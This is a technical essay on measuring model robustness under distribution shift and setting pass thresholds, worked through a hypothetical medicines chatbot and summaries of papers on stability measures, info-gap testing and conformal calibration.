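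If any aspect of the inputs can change, requests that fail become 1.85 times as common, whatever their topic, and the strata keep almost the same shares. A company that monitored only topics and languages would probably not notice this, but it would notice the problem early if only the mix of strata could change.

Large deviations theory, the study of how unlikely extreme averages are, lets us convert nats into probabilities. In m requests drawn at random from the reference distribution, the chance that the average loss reaches r is at most e^(−m × I(r)). For 100 requests, the chance that at least 5% fail is therefore at most 45%. The chance that their mix of strata implies a failure rate of 5% or more is at most about one in 900,000. Both bounds apply to unlucky samples from unchanged traffic, so they don't measure how likely users are to change what they ask.

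### Measuring the shift on inputs or on losses

KL divergence between inputs is infinite if deployment contains anything that the reference distribution lacks. If one deployment request in a million is a photograph and the reference distribution has none, the formula divides by zero. The divergence is also infinite if every request is a photograph, so it can't be used to tell these two shifts apart.

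Namkoong and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by measuring the shift in losses rather than inputs. A photograph that the assistant misreads then counts as one more failure, and the suite already contains failures. If photographs made up 5% of traffic and all of them failed, the divergence between the old and new losses would be 0.031 nats, well beyond the 0.0081 that the assistant can withstand. Changes in the right answers also count, because they show up as failures. The problem returns if losses vary in severity and deployment brings one worse than any in the tests. Namkoong and colleagues consider this a minor limitation because testers can often reasonably assume that losses have a long, continuous range.

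Measuring pass/fail losses also adds nothing to a comparison between models. The result depends only on p and r, so the model with the lower nominal failure rate always looks more stable. Suppose a rival assistant fails on 2.5% of routine questions, 4% of interaction questions, 6% of children's doses and 8% of requests in other languages. Its nominal failure rate is 3.2%, and its distance to 5% is 0.0045 nats, against 0.0081 for the original. But if only the mix of strata can change, the rival's distance is 0.63 nats, against 0.137 for the original. The rival fails more often on average but is far less sensitive to changes in who is asking. A company that expects its users to change should probably prefer the rival, as long as the failure rate within each stratum is likely to hold.

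### Two experiments on stability

Namkoong and colleagues simulated three policies for choosing which waiting job a server should handle next. The first was a neural network trained on the simulated queue, the second was a simple rule based on the cost of further delay and the speed of service, and the third took jobs in order of arrival. The threshold was about twice the neural network's average cost.

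| Policy | Average cost | Stability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1,869 | 0.225 |
| Simple rule | 1,904 | 0.236 |
| Order of arrival | 2,337 | 0.108 |

The neural network had the lowest average cost, but the simple rule was slightly more stable, and its lead in stability grew at higher thresholds. Namkoong and colleagues then simulated five shifts, such as a sudden increase in arrivals and a gradual slowdown in service, and the simple rule performed much better than the network. A stability lead of 0.011 nats would have been weak evidence for predicting this, so the comparison across thresholds was more informative than any single figure.

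In their other experiment, they trained three models on 2015 data from a US health survey to predict whether a person on a low income had visited a doctor's office in the previous two weeks. They allowed only a short list of variables to shift, including employment, health status and hospital stays, and assumed that everything else would keep the same relationship to those variables. This is the same approach as allowing only the mix of strata to change, but there are too many combinations of variables to measure a failure rate for each, so they trained another model to estimate each person's chance of a wrong prediction. The threshold was an error rate of 44%, about three times the rate in the tests.

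| Model | Test error | Stability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.87% | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |

LightGBM had the lowest error in the 2015 tests and the lowest stability. On data from later years, up to 2018, it performed much worse, while the other two models held up. It had relied too much on the number of home visits by health professionals, the distribution of which changed a great deal.

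Stability scores identified the model that would fail, but the gaps between scores didn't match the gaps in later performance. Random forest scored only 0.07 nats above LightGBM but did far better in later years. Logistic regression scored 0.26 nats above random forest but did about equally well. Namkoong and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons. The nearest harmful shift is one of many possible, and real users may never produce it.

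### Why large losses need more data

Stability is harder to estimate when the threshold is far above the average loss. The average of e^(λℓ) then depends mostly on a few extreme losses, and a sample may contain none of them. Namkoong and colleagues prove this for losses whose tails shrink roughly exponentially. At moderate thresholds, the error of the plug-in estimator shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many tests halve it. Above a certain threshold, and apart from logarithmic factors, it shrinks in proportion to

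n^(−α/(σr)),

where σ is the rate at which the tail shrinks and α is a number between a half and 1 that describes its shape. If α is 0.8 and σr is 4, the exponent is −0.2, and halving the error takes 32 times as many tests. They also prove that no other estimator can avoid this slowdown.

Pass/fail losses have no long tail, but the stability estimate can still be imprecise. With 1,000 tests, the 95% interval for the assistant's nominal failure rate runs from 1.7% to 3.7%, and the corresponding distances to a 5% failure rate run from 0.022 nats down to 0.002. A company that reports stability to two significant figures should therefore report an interval too.

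### Allowing inputs to change

Reweighting the test cases can make misspelled questions more common only if the suite already contains some. In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) therefore allow a shift to alter test cases as well as reweight them. They use optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement of probability.

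Let x̂ᵢ be an input in the suite, xᵢ its altered version and wᵢ its new weight, where every weight starts at 1. Stability is then the lowest possible value of

(1/n) Σ [θ₁wᵢ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² + θ₂(wᵢ log wᵢ − wᵢ + 1)]

at which the weights still average 1 and the weighted average loss reaches r. The first term in the brackets is the cost of altering inputs and the second is the cost of reweighting them, with prices θ₁ and θ₂. If θ₁ is infinite, inputs can't change and the measure reduces to KL divergence. If θ₂ is infinite, the weights can't change, so the shift has to consist entirely of altered inputs.

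The calculation is manageable for pass/fail losses. For each test case, testers find d, the squared size of the smallest alteration that makes the model fail, which is zero if it fails already. Stability is then

max over λ of {λr − θ₂ log E_P[e^(max(0, λ − θ₁d)/θ₂)]}.

Neural networks are harder because we usually can't find the smallest harmful alteration exactly. Blanchet and colleagues search for it by changing each input in small steps that increase the loss, adjusting λ between rounds. If the search misses an easy way to make the model fail, the estimate of the model's stability will be too high.

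Suppose misspelling the medicine would turn a right answer into a wrong one in one request in ten. The testers set θ₂ to 1 and the penalty for a misspelling, θ₁d, to 0.01. Misspelling the medicine in 2.3% of requests would then raise the failure rate to 5% with a penalty of 0.00023, a 35th of the penalty for reweighting alone. If they had set the penalty for a misspelling to 1 instead, reweighting would have had the lower penalty. The testers have to justify these values, for instance by looking at how often real users misspell medicines.

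Blanchet and colleagues tested their measure on models that predict whether a Californian earns more than $50,000 a year. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which trains the model on altered inputs, and with a method that gives more weight to cases with large losses. Adversarial training produced the most stable model when the measure set a low penalty for altering inputs, and the weighting method did so when the measure set a low penalty for reweighting cases. Both methods produced more stable models than ordinary training, but a method designed for one kind of shift did not necessarily protect against the other.

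They also altered one feature at a time to find which could most easily push the error rate to 40%. For both a small neural network and a logistic regression, one of the most sensitive features recorded whether a person was American Indian. The neural network was 82% accurate overall but only 72% for the racial group on which it did worst. Adversarial training on the American Indian feature alone raised accuracy for that group more than training on all the racial features did. The nature of the shift was probably a more useful result here than its size.

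This measure doesn't capture changes in the right answer, such as when a regulator issues a new warning about a medicine. Blanchet and colleagues treat examples with different labels as infinitely far apart, which excludes any shift that changes a label.

The measure also needs a sensible distance between inputs. Squared differences work for ages and incomes but not for sentences. Liu's talk slides, *An Inductive Modeling of Distribution Shifts Enhances Trustworthy AI* (2025), propose a distance for text based on similarity of meaning and the ratio of the two lengths. (The printed formula assigns larger distances to texts with more similar meanings, which is presumably a slip.) Liu applied the measure to eight small open language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Their ranking changed with the error threshold and with how heavily the measure penalized altering inputs and reweighting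 them. Mistral 7B was especially stable on harmless questions but much less so at refusing harmful ones. The slides give no table of results and the models are old, but there is no obvious reason to expect newer models to keep one ranking under every kind of shift.

A small change in meaning can also matter more than a large one. "Can I give this to my 12-year-old?" and "Can I give this to my 12-month-old?" would score as similar on most measures, but they need different answers. When an alteration changes the right answer, the test is fair only if a pharmacist judges the new question afresh.

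### The worst part of the existing traffic

Testers can also look for the part of the test data on which the model does worst. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) calculates the highest average loss in any subpopulation that makes up a chosen share s of the data. A smaller s allows a more extreme shift.

For the medicines assistant, the worst 30% of requests are the three harder strata, which have a combined failure rate of 6.7%. Adding routine questions lowers the rate to 5% when the subpopulation contains 42.5% of traffic. No group can then be more than 2.35 (1/0.425) times as common as in the reference distribution. The fractional-error model gave the same limit.

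Rare groups therefore stay fairly rare under this measure too. A regional launch could bring tenfold growth in other languages. To allow for that, the testers would need to set s to 10%, and the failure rate in the worst tenth of traffic is 12%. The failure rate after the launch would be 5.9%, so the estimate would be about twice as high as necessary.

Subbaswamy and colleagues reduce this pessimism by controlling what can change. Testers list some variables whose distribution has to stay the same, Z, and others that can shift, W. If μ(W, Z) is the expected loss for a given combination, the worst-case loss is

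max over k of (1/s) E_P[k(W, Z) μ(W, Z)], with E_P[k(W, Z) | Z] = s,

where k is the probability, between 0 and 1, of including a case. The condition on the right means that the same share of every type of Z enters the subpopulation. In a hospital, for example, testers could change how doctors order blood tests while keeping the patients' ages and illnesses the same.

The procedure splits the data into several parts. For each part, testers use the rest of the data to train one model that predicts μ and another that predicts the cut-off above which a case belongs to the worst share s for its value of Z. They select the cases above the cut-off and use the actual losses to correct for errors in the predicted ones. If the models meet certain accuracy conditions, the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and its confidence interval is valid. The estimate's variance is roughly proportional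 to 1/s², so small subpopulations need large data sets.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested this on a model for diagnosing sepsis. They trained it on emergency department records from one hospital, where doctors ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of patients, and evaluated it on 10,000 others from the same hospital. At a second hospital in the same network, with similar patients, doctors ordered the test for 23%. When s was 39%, the worst subpopulation at the first hospital also had an ordering rate of 23%. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was about the same as the estimate for that subpopulation and well within its 95% confidence interval.

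This is encouraging, since the estimate used data only from the first hospital. But Subbaswamy and colleagues used the second hospital's ordering rate to choose which value of s to compare, and a company that had not foreseen a shift would not know which value to use. They also measured accuracy in data where only 2.1% of patients had sepsis. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would have been 97.9% accurate under every shift they allowed, despite missing every case. Testers should therefore measure missed cases separately.

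The worst subpopulation also showed why the model might fail. As s became smaller, the link between having sepsis and receiving a test weakened. Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that the model would do worse in hospitals that test patients widely rather than selectively, a warning that could go on a product label.

A subpopulation of a dataset can't include situations missing from that dataset. Subbaswamy and colleagues note, for example, that records from an emergency department can't show how a model will perform in intensive care, where different events occur.

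Thams and colleagues object that it is hard to know what size of subpopulation is plausible. They simulated a hospital that tests 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. For any subpopulation size s below 27%, the worst case was a hospital that tested every healthy patient and no sick ones. A developer who saw only the resulting loss might reject a good model for performing badly at a hospital that could not exist.

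### Naming the shift

The alternative that Thams and colleagues propose is to write down a formula for the change itself. For a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a doctor orders a test, the formula adds a number δ to the log-odds:

new probability = σ(η + δ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and η is the original log-odds, which may depend on the patient. A single δ raises or lowers testing for everyone. With separate values for sick and healthy patients, testers can limit how far the two may move apart, and so rule out the impossible hospital. The worst case is the highest loss for any δ within an agreed limit.

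The medicines company could define δ as the change in the log-odds that a request is in a language other than English, and hold everything else fixed. The assistant reaches its 5% limit at δ = 2.16, when other languages make up 15% of traffic. Managers are more likely to have a useful opinion about that share of traffic than about a shift measured in nats.

With dozens of changing variables, a direct search for the worst combination is slow and unreliable. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the loss near the reference distribution:

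loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ.

Here g and H describe how the loss varies with each variable and each pair of variables, and testers can estimate both from the existing test data. Finding the worst δ of limited size is then a standard problem that computers can solve quickly.

They tested this on computer-generated photographs of faces, which let them create new images under any shift and measure its true effect. The model classified gender, and 31 parameters controlled how common attributes such as baldness and lipstick were in different groups. Across 100 simulations, the approximation took 0.01 seconds and found shifts that lowered average accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. A search that reweighted the test images took 2.14 seconds and found shifts that lowered accuracy only to 88.9%. The search also estimated accuracy under its own shifts less well, predicting 82.1% when the true figure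 was 88.9%, while the approximation predicted 86.3% when the true figure was 87.4%.

In one typical case, the shift included more bald older women, fewer bald men and fewer women wearing lipstick. The model had evidently used these attributes to guess gender.

The approximation is accurate only for small shifts. In a region where a fifth of requests arrive in other languages, δ is 2.51, and the approximation gives a failure rate of 4.6%. The true rate is 5.9%, so a company that relied on the approximation would expect to meet its requirement but miss it. Calculating the rate directly is easy in this example, and testers should do so for any large shift that appears safe under the approximation.

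Naming the shift also limits the analysis to variables that testers have recorded and thought to include. The face experiment covered changes in how common glasses or beards were, but not a new camera that made every photograph look different. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst case can be falsely reassuring if testers leave out an important change.

### Fixing the size of the shift instead

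Stability starts from an unacceptable loss and looks for the nearest shift that causes it. Distributionally robust evaluation works the other way round. Testers fix a size, ρ, and report the worst loss within it:

worst loss = max {E_Q[ℓ] : D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ}.

Subbaswamy and colleagues do this with s in place of ρ, and Thams and colleagues do it with a limit on δ. Researchers also train models to minimize this worst loss.

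For a given measure, both approaches use the same curve. If only the mix of strata can change, the medicines assistant's worst-case failure rate is 3.2% for a shift of 0.0081 nats and 5% for a shift of 0.137 nats. If anything can change, the rate is 5% at 0.0081 nats and 14.7% at 0.137 nats.

Namkoong and colleagues prefer to fix the loss because people can judge a tolerable error rate or cost more easily than a plausible divergence. This is a good argument when comparing models, but if the company has to decide whether one model is good enough, it still has to judge whether 0.137 nats is a large divergence. Measuring stability leaves that judgement to the end, where everyone can at least see it. Yu and colleagues argue more generally that some assumption about the kind and degree of shift is unavoidable, because no model can handle inputs that are nothing like its training data.

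To help with this judgement, the company can calculate the KL divergence between the mixes of requests before and after earlier launches. If it plans to enter a region where a fifth of requests arrive in other languages, that mix diverges from the reference distribution by 0.298 nats, about twice what the assistant is sure to withstand. But a shift larger than the stability figure need not cause a failure. If all the traffic became routine questions, the divergence would be even larger, at 0.357 nats, but the failure rate would fall to 1%. The stability figure guarantees only that smaller shifts are safe, so for larger ones the testers have to look at what changed.

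### Matching the measure to the worry

The right measure depends on what the company thinks might change and on what its testers can justify.

| Worry | Suitable measure | What the testers have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Known groups become more or less common | KL divergence over strata | A reliable failure rate for each stratum |
| Failures become more common for reasons nobody can name | KL divergence on losses | Losses that vary in severity, if they want to compare models |
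| Familiar questions arrive in an altered form | Optimal transport | A distance between inputs, and prices for alteration and reweighting |
| One practice changes while the population stays the same | Worst subpopulation with some variables fixed | A list of what can change, a plausible size and plenty of data |
| A specific change is likely | Named shift | A formula for the change and a limit on its size |
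| New kinds of input appear | Contamination model | A limit on how often the model fails on them |

For the medicines assistant, a named shift in languages suits a planned regional launch, and KL divergence over strata suits a year of ordinary growth. Neither covers photographs or a new class of medicine, so the company also needs the contamination model. To allow for a regulator's new warning, the testers should either measure the shift on losses or count the affected questions as unfamiliar.

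The company should choose its measures before it compares candidates. Otherwise a manager could pick whichever measure favours the assistant they already prefer, since one favours the original by 0.0081 nats to 0.0045 and another favours the rival by 0.63 to 0.137. The worst-case shares are also useful, because a pharmacist who has worked on the telephone line may well know whether questions about children's doses could double, even if they can't interpret 0.137 nats.

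## Setting the pass threshold and the number of tests

The medicines company can set a pass threshold by running the robustness calculation backwards. It first decides how much unfamiliar traffic a passing assistant must withstand, then works out how many failures it can accept in testing.

### Working back from the requirement

Under the contamination model, the worst-case failure rate is p + h(1 − p). For this to be no higher than the requirement, r, the nominal failure rate has to satisfy

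p ≤ (r − h)/(1 − h).

Suppose the company sets h to 2%, its estimate of the share of last year's traffic that the sample missed. With r at 5%, the nominal failure rate can be at most 0.03/0.98, or 3.06%. Out of 1,000 requests, an assistant at this limit would fail 30 of the 980 familiar ones and, in the worst case, all 20 unfamiliar ones.

If h equals r, the formula gives zero, and if h is larger, the result is negative. A company that expects 5% of traffic to be photographs, and doesn't know how the assistant handles them, can't justify a 5% promise unless the assistant passes every test. If testers can show that the assistant fails on at most a share c of unfamiliar requests, the limit becomes (r − hc)/(1 − h). If c is 20% because the assistant refers most of these users to a pharmacist, the limit for the same 5% promise is 4.7% when h is 2% and 4.2% when h is 5%.

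### Allowing for sampling error

The 3.06% limit applies to the true nominal failure rate, and a finite sample gives only an estimate of that. The exact binomial bound, which statisticians also call the Clopper–Pearson bound, allows for the difference. If an assistant's true failure rate is q, the chance of k or fewer failures in n randomly drawn tests is

Σ C(n, i) qⁱ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k.

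Testers set q to the limit and find the largest k for which this chance is no more than 5%. An assistant whose true rate is at or above the limit then has at most a 5% chance of passing.

With 1,000 tests and no allowance for shift, q is 5% and the company can allow 38 failures. At that failure rate, the chance of 38 or fewer failures is 4.4%, and the chance of 39 or fewer is 6.0%. With a 2% allowance for unfamiliar requests, q is 3.06% and the company can allow 21 failures. The pass threshold, t, is therefore 3.8% without the allowance and 2.1% with it.

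The assistant had 27 failures, so it passes only without the allowance. Its robustness of 2.4% is more than the 2% the company asked for, but that figure treats the measured failure rate as exact. The assistant may well be robust enough, but it fails because 1,000 tests are too few to show this.

The 95% confidence level accounts only for sampling error. Passing the test supports the claim that the failure rate will stay at or below 5% if no more than 2% of requests are unfamiliar, but it is not evidence that the unfamiliar share will stay that low.

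The bound is also valid only if the cases are independent and drawn at random from the reference distribution. If the testers drew equal numbers from each stratum, they should instead calculate the upper bound from the weighted estimate and its standard error, which gives about 3.6%. If many cases are variations on the same questions, the effective number of tests is smaller and the bound should be looser.

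Testing several versions also weakens the guarantee. If the company tests five versions that are exactly at the limit, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 23%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% among the versions. Each version then has to pass at 99% confidence, which allows 18 failures instead of 21.

### How many tests to run

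The table shows how many failures the company can allow as the suite grows. The last column is for an assistant whose true nominal failure rate is 2.7%, which is low enough to pass with the 2% allowance.

| Tests | Failures allowed, no allowance for shift | Failures allowed, h = 2% | Chance that the assistant passes with h = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 38 | 21 | 14% |
| 2,000 | 83 | 48 | 23% |
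| 5,000 | 224 | 132 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 463 | 277 | 68% |

With 1,000 tests, the company would reject this assistant about six times in seven. To have an 80% chance of passing it, the company would need about 13,500 tests, which would take pharmacists 675 hours to judge at three minutes an answer. Without the allowance for shift, about 500 tests would give the same chance, because the assistant's failure rate is much further below 5% than below 3.06%.

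More tests help even though they can't correct for shift. They reduce the margin for sampling error, which raises the pass threshold from 2.1% with 1,000 tests to 2.8% with 10,000. The threshold never rises above 3.06%, however large the suite is, because more tests don't reduce the allowance for unfamiliar requests.

Improving the assistant often takes less work than testing it more. If its true failure rate were 1.5%, it would have about a 95% chance of passing with 1,000 tests. Very small suites can reject even an assistant this good. With the 2% allowance, the smallest suite that any assistant could pass has 97 cases and permits no failures, and an assistant with a 1.5% failure rate would have only a 23% chance of passing it.

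The company has to fix the number of tests in advance. If testers check the count as they go and stop as soon as it is low enough, a bad assistant has many chances to pass, and the 5% error rate no longer holds.

### When the assumptions behind the test are wrong

The binomial calculation can be wrong if, for example, the cases are not independent or the judge makes mistakes. In principle, statisticians can correct for a known violation of its assumptions. *Tests of the Mean with Distributional Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2009) applies info-gap analysis to violations whose nature is unknown. Its examples come mainly from ecology and epidemiology, where analysts may have to rely on museum collections or 150 years of bird sightings by observers of uneven skill.

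A statistical test can decide between two possible values for a population's average. Analysts calculate a statistic, y, from their measurements and reject the lower value if y exceeds a critical value, q. They choose q so that, if the lower value is true and their assumptions hold, y exceeds q with a small probability, α*, the nominal error rate. If F̃ is the cumulative distribution they assume for y when the lower value is true, then F̃(q) = 1 − α*.

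The true distribution, F, may be different. Ben-Haim's uncertainty model allows it to differ by up to h in cumulative probability at every point:

|F(y) − F̃(y)| ≤ h for all y.

In the worst case F(q) is 1 − α* − h, so the chance of a false rejection is α* + h. If the analysts can tolerate an effective error rate of α, robustness is

ĥ = α − α*.

A test with a nominal error rate of 0.01 has no robustness if the analysts will accept no more than 0.01. If they can accept up to 0.05, its robustness is 0.04.

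The same subtraction applies to power, the chance that the test detects a higher average when there is one. Ben-Haim uses a t test in which the two averages are one standard deviation apart. With nominal error at 0.01, nominal power is 0.54 for nine measurements, 0.76 for 12 and 0.998 for 31. Subtracting a robustness of 0.04 leaves 0.50, 0.72 and 0.96. An analyst who considers 0.50 too low and 0.72 adequate would take 12 measurements. Ben-Haim adds that the two kinds of error may need different amounts of robustness, because researchers have often studied the healthy state of a population more thoroughly than the unhealthy one.

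For the medicines company, a false rejection would mean passing an assistant that should have failed. To keep the chance of this within 5% even if the cumulative probabilities are wrong by four percentage points, the testers should set the nominal error rate to 1%, which means allowing 18 failures in 1,000 tests instead of 21.

Robustness of 0.04 may give less protection than Ben-Haim suggests. He suggests that it covers an outlying subpopulation of up to 4%, however its members are distributed. But his h describes the distribution of the statistic, which depends on the whole sample. If 4% of individual measurements come from an outlying group, a sample of nine has a 31% chance of including at least one, so the distribution of the statistic could change by much more than 0.04.

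Judging errors could similarly have a large effect on the company's test. If an assistant's true failure rate is 3.06%, a judge that misses one failure in five raises the chance of recording 21 or fewer failures from 4% to 28%. With a limit of 18, the chance would still be 11%. Having pharmacists check a sample of accepted answers would help more here than a stricter significance level.

### When no failure has appeared

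The same paper gives an example of tests that find nothing wrong. Researchers can test a deer for chronic wasting disease by injecting mice with an extract from its antler velvet. If the deer was infected, a characteristic protein should appear in the mice after some time. If the protein hasn't appeared in any of them, the deer may be healthy, or the mice may just be slow to react.

Ben-Haim's estimated distribution of reaction times is normal, with a mean of 450 days and a standard deviation of 20 days. Under this estimate, an infected sample has a 0.6% chance of taking more than 500 days to produce a reaction. But experiments have found that mice injected with velvet from diseased deer often show no protein even after an unusually long time. His uncertainty model therefore allows an extra share h of the probability to lie in a long tail beyond 490 days.

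If the mice react independently, the chance that all n of them miss a real infection is the product of their separate chances. When the waiting times are long, robustness is approximately

ĥ ≈ (g/490) × P^(1/n),

where g is the geometric mean of the waiting times in days and P is the highest acceptable chance of a miss. Ben-Haim's five mice have waited between 500 and 530 days. With P at 5%, robustness is about 4% with one mouse, 23% with two and 57% with all five.

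These gains depend on the tests being independent, which they may not be. If the extract contained too little of the infectious protein, all five mice could stay clear for that same reason, and testing a sixth would add little evidence.

The medicines company has a similar problem with dangerous doses for children. If 1,000 tests produce no dangerous answers, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 0.3%. If the company's limit is 0.5%, its robustness is 0.2%, or one unfamiliar request in 500. With 10,000 clean tests, robustness would rise to 0.47%, but no number of clean tests could raise it above 0.5%.

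Extra mice help much more than extra test cases because every mouse checks the same deer, while each test case checks a different request. The company could get a comparable benefit by checking each answer several times before the user sees it, for example with a dose table and a separate model, if the checks don't tend to miss the same errors.

### Thresholds for individual answers

The company could also set a confidence threshold for individual answers, below which the assistant refers the user to a pharmacist instead of answering. Conformal calibration is a family of methods for choosing such thresholds from labelled examples.

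In the basic version, the model chooses from a fixed list of possible answers. Testers give each labelled example a score for how strongly the model's prediction disagrees with the right answer. With 99 examples and a target error rate of 10%, they take the 90th smallest score as the threshold. For a new question, the system returns every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new question comes from the same source as the examples, its right answer's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores, so the returned set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. Researchers call this percentage the coverage.

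The argument holds for any model and any shape of distribution, provided the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition, but a shift in deployment usually violates it. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that no method can guarantee coverage under arbitrary test distributions.

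Testers can correct for a limited shift, but the size of the correction depends on which data are contaminated. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that if a share ε of the labelled examples is corrupt and future requests are clean, the error rate can rise from α to at most α/(1 − ε). Testers can compensate by calibrating at α(1 − ε), a correction that *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) also describes. With α at 5% and ε at 2%, the error rate could rise to only 5.1%, and calibrating at 4.9% would keep it within 5%.

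If instead the labelled examples are clean and 2% of future requests are unfamiliar, the error rate could rise to 0.98 × 5% + 2%, or 6.9%. The company would have to calibrate at 3.06%, the same limit as for the whole assistant. Junk in last year's logs is therefore much less of a threat than an equal share of unfamiliar requests, because junk can make up at most 2% of the evidence, while every unfamiliar request could fail.

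*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) bounds the loss of coverage by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Ben-Haim's uncertainty model for statistical tests uses the same distance. This distance is often much smaller than total variation, so it gives a less pessimistic guarantee. But testers still can't measure it on the scores without labelled examples from the new distribution.

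### What happens when a threshold moves to new data

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds for whether a model answers or abstains. They applied the exact binomial bound to the answers each candidate threshold would allow, and chose the most permissive threshold whose upper bound on the error rate was at most 10%. They used three open models that are small by current standards, with four to eight billion parameters.

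On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the method worked fairly well when the calibration and test questions came from the same pool. Qwen3-4B answered 85% of questions with an average error rate of 7%. However, its error rate exceeded 10% in 11% of trials, more than the 5% allowed. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but a valid bound should account for the set's size. The excess probably comes more from choosing the most permissive of 100 thresholds on the same data, and from chance variation in the test questions.

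Thresholds calibrated on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions with ten options each, were safe on ARC but so strict that they made the models nearly useless. Two of the three models answered no questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 29%, compared with 70% when its threshold was calibrated on ARC.

Moving a threshold from NQ Open to TriviaQA, both open-ended question sets, also produced no answers. Salem and colleagues conclude that the two sets are too different, but thresholds calibrated on up to 500 TriviaQA questions produced no answers either, so the change of data can't be the whole explanation. The models' confidence scores may not have separated right answers from wrong ones well enough.

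A threshold set on easier inputs and applied to harder ones is more dangerous than the reverse. *SCOPE* (2026) studies language models that judge which of two answers is better, with a target error rate of 10%. Thresholds set on an easier benchmark gave error rates of up to 20% on harder ones, while thresholds set on harder benchmarks gave 3.5% to 6.7% on the easier one. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for a method that decides how much of a model's reasoning to accept before an error appears. With a target of 5%, a threshold set on arithmetic gave 14.8% errors on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. A threshold set on GSM8K gave 5.1% on arithmetic, though this result was not guaranteed.

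The company can't rely on a rule that harder calibration data are always safe, because it may not know which questions are hard for the assistant. A new class of medicine might lead to short, simple questions that the assistant answers incorrectly with high confidence.

The mix of familiar questions also affects the error rate. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ARC questions, then tested on a set in which half were hard. Qwen's error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials. The difficulty groups came from the same confidence score as the threshold, which could have exaggerated the problem, so they repeated the test with groups based on another model's score. Qwen's error rate still exceeded 10% in 31% of trials. Setting a separate threshold for each difficulty group almost eliminated such trials for Qwen and Llama, but not for the third model, Gemma-3-4B.

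A change in how the model runs can invalidate a threshold even when the questions stay the same. When Salem and colleagues changed the prompt to ask Qwen for step-by-step reasoning, its error rate under the old threshold rose to 20%. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, and temperature, which controls how often the model gives less probable answers. Operators often change these settings to save memory or alter a model's style.

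In tests of eight small models on MMLU-Pro with a target coverage of 90%, average coverage was 90.2% when calibration and deployment used the same settings. When the calibration settings differed, it fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case. The effect varied widely between models and datasets, and coverage sometimes rose. One proposed remedy is to calibrate a threshold for each combination of settings and use the largest, so that the returned set includes the right answer often enough under all of them. This works only for settings the testers have tried, and it can return sets with too many answers to be useful.

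The most extreme results come from fake-speech detectors. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, tested 11 public detectors on 2,732 hours of synthetic speech in 66 languages. They set one threshold for each detector using existing collections of real and fake speech, then applied it to every language. The threshold was the point where the detector accepted fakes as often as it rejected real recordings.

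One detector, nes2net, caught 99.8% of the fakes in Chechen and 0.01% of those in Catalan. Another, aasist3, caught 99.85% of the fakes in Danish and 0.24% of those in Welsh, although the same speech synthesizer had produced the fakes in both languages. These results make it harder to dismiss the contamination model's assumption that a system might fail on every unfamiliar input, since nes2net missed nearly every fake in Catalan.

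High detection rates in this study can also mislead, because the new recordings were all fake and Borodin and colleagues could not measure how often each detector would reject real speakers. The detector aasist3 caught an average of 90% of fakes per language, the best result of the 11 detectors, but at its chosen threshold it had also wrongly rejected about 41% of real recordings in the calibration data.

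### Getting enough examples for a new threshold

When the data change, the most reliable remedy is to recalibrate on labelled examples from the new source. For Llama, calibrating on 50 ARC questions gave a threshold that let it answer 28% of questions, and using 500 raised this to 70%. With 25, it answered none, because even if all 25 answers are right, the exact binomial upper bound on the error rate is 11.3%, above the 10% target. Meeting that target requires at least 29 correct answers.

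By contrast, *Pause and Reflect* (2026) reports that 25 labelled prompts from the new source restored error control in every case it tried, although the models answered fewer questions. For a target error rate α, its method needs only 1/α − 1 examples (nine for a 10% target), because it controls the error rate on average over possible calibration sets. Salem and colleagues want 95% confidence in the particular threshold chosen. A company that calibrates once and then serves thousands of users should probably prefer their stricter guarantee.

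Incorrect labels can make the threshold too strict or too permissive. When Salem and colleagues randomly reversed 10% of the labels on Qwen's calibration answers, the share of questions it answered fell from 85% to 9%. Most of its answers were right, so most of the reversals marked correct answers as wrong. Salem and colleagues describe this caution as desirable, but it depends on the errors being random. An automated judge that labels failures as successes would make the threshold too permissive.

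### Who chooses the allowance

*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) proves that without a correction for wrong labels, there is always some scoring method that loses coverage. It gives such a correction, but testers must know how large the label errors could be to use it. The contamination formula has the same limitation, because someone must supply h before the formula can give a pass threshold.

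Small changes in h have a large effect on how many failures the company can allow. With 1,000 tests and a 5% requirement, it can allow 38 failures if h is zero, 29 if h is 1%, 21 if h is 2% and only four if h is 4%. A product manager who wants to release the assistant will be tempted to argue for a small h, especially after seeing the results. Someone whose bonus and reputation don't depend on the launch date should choose h before testing.

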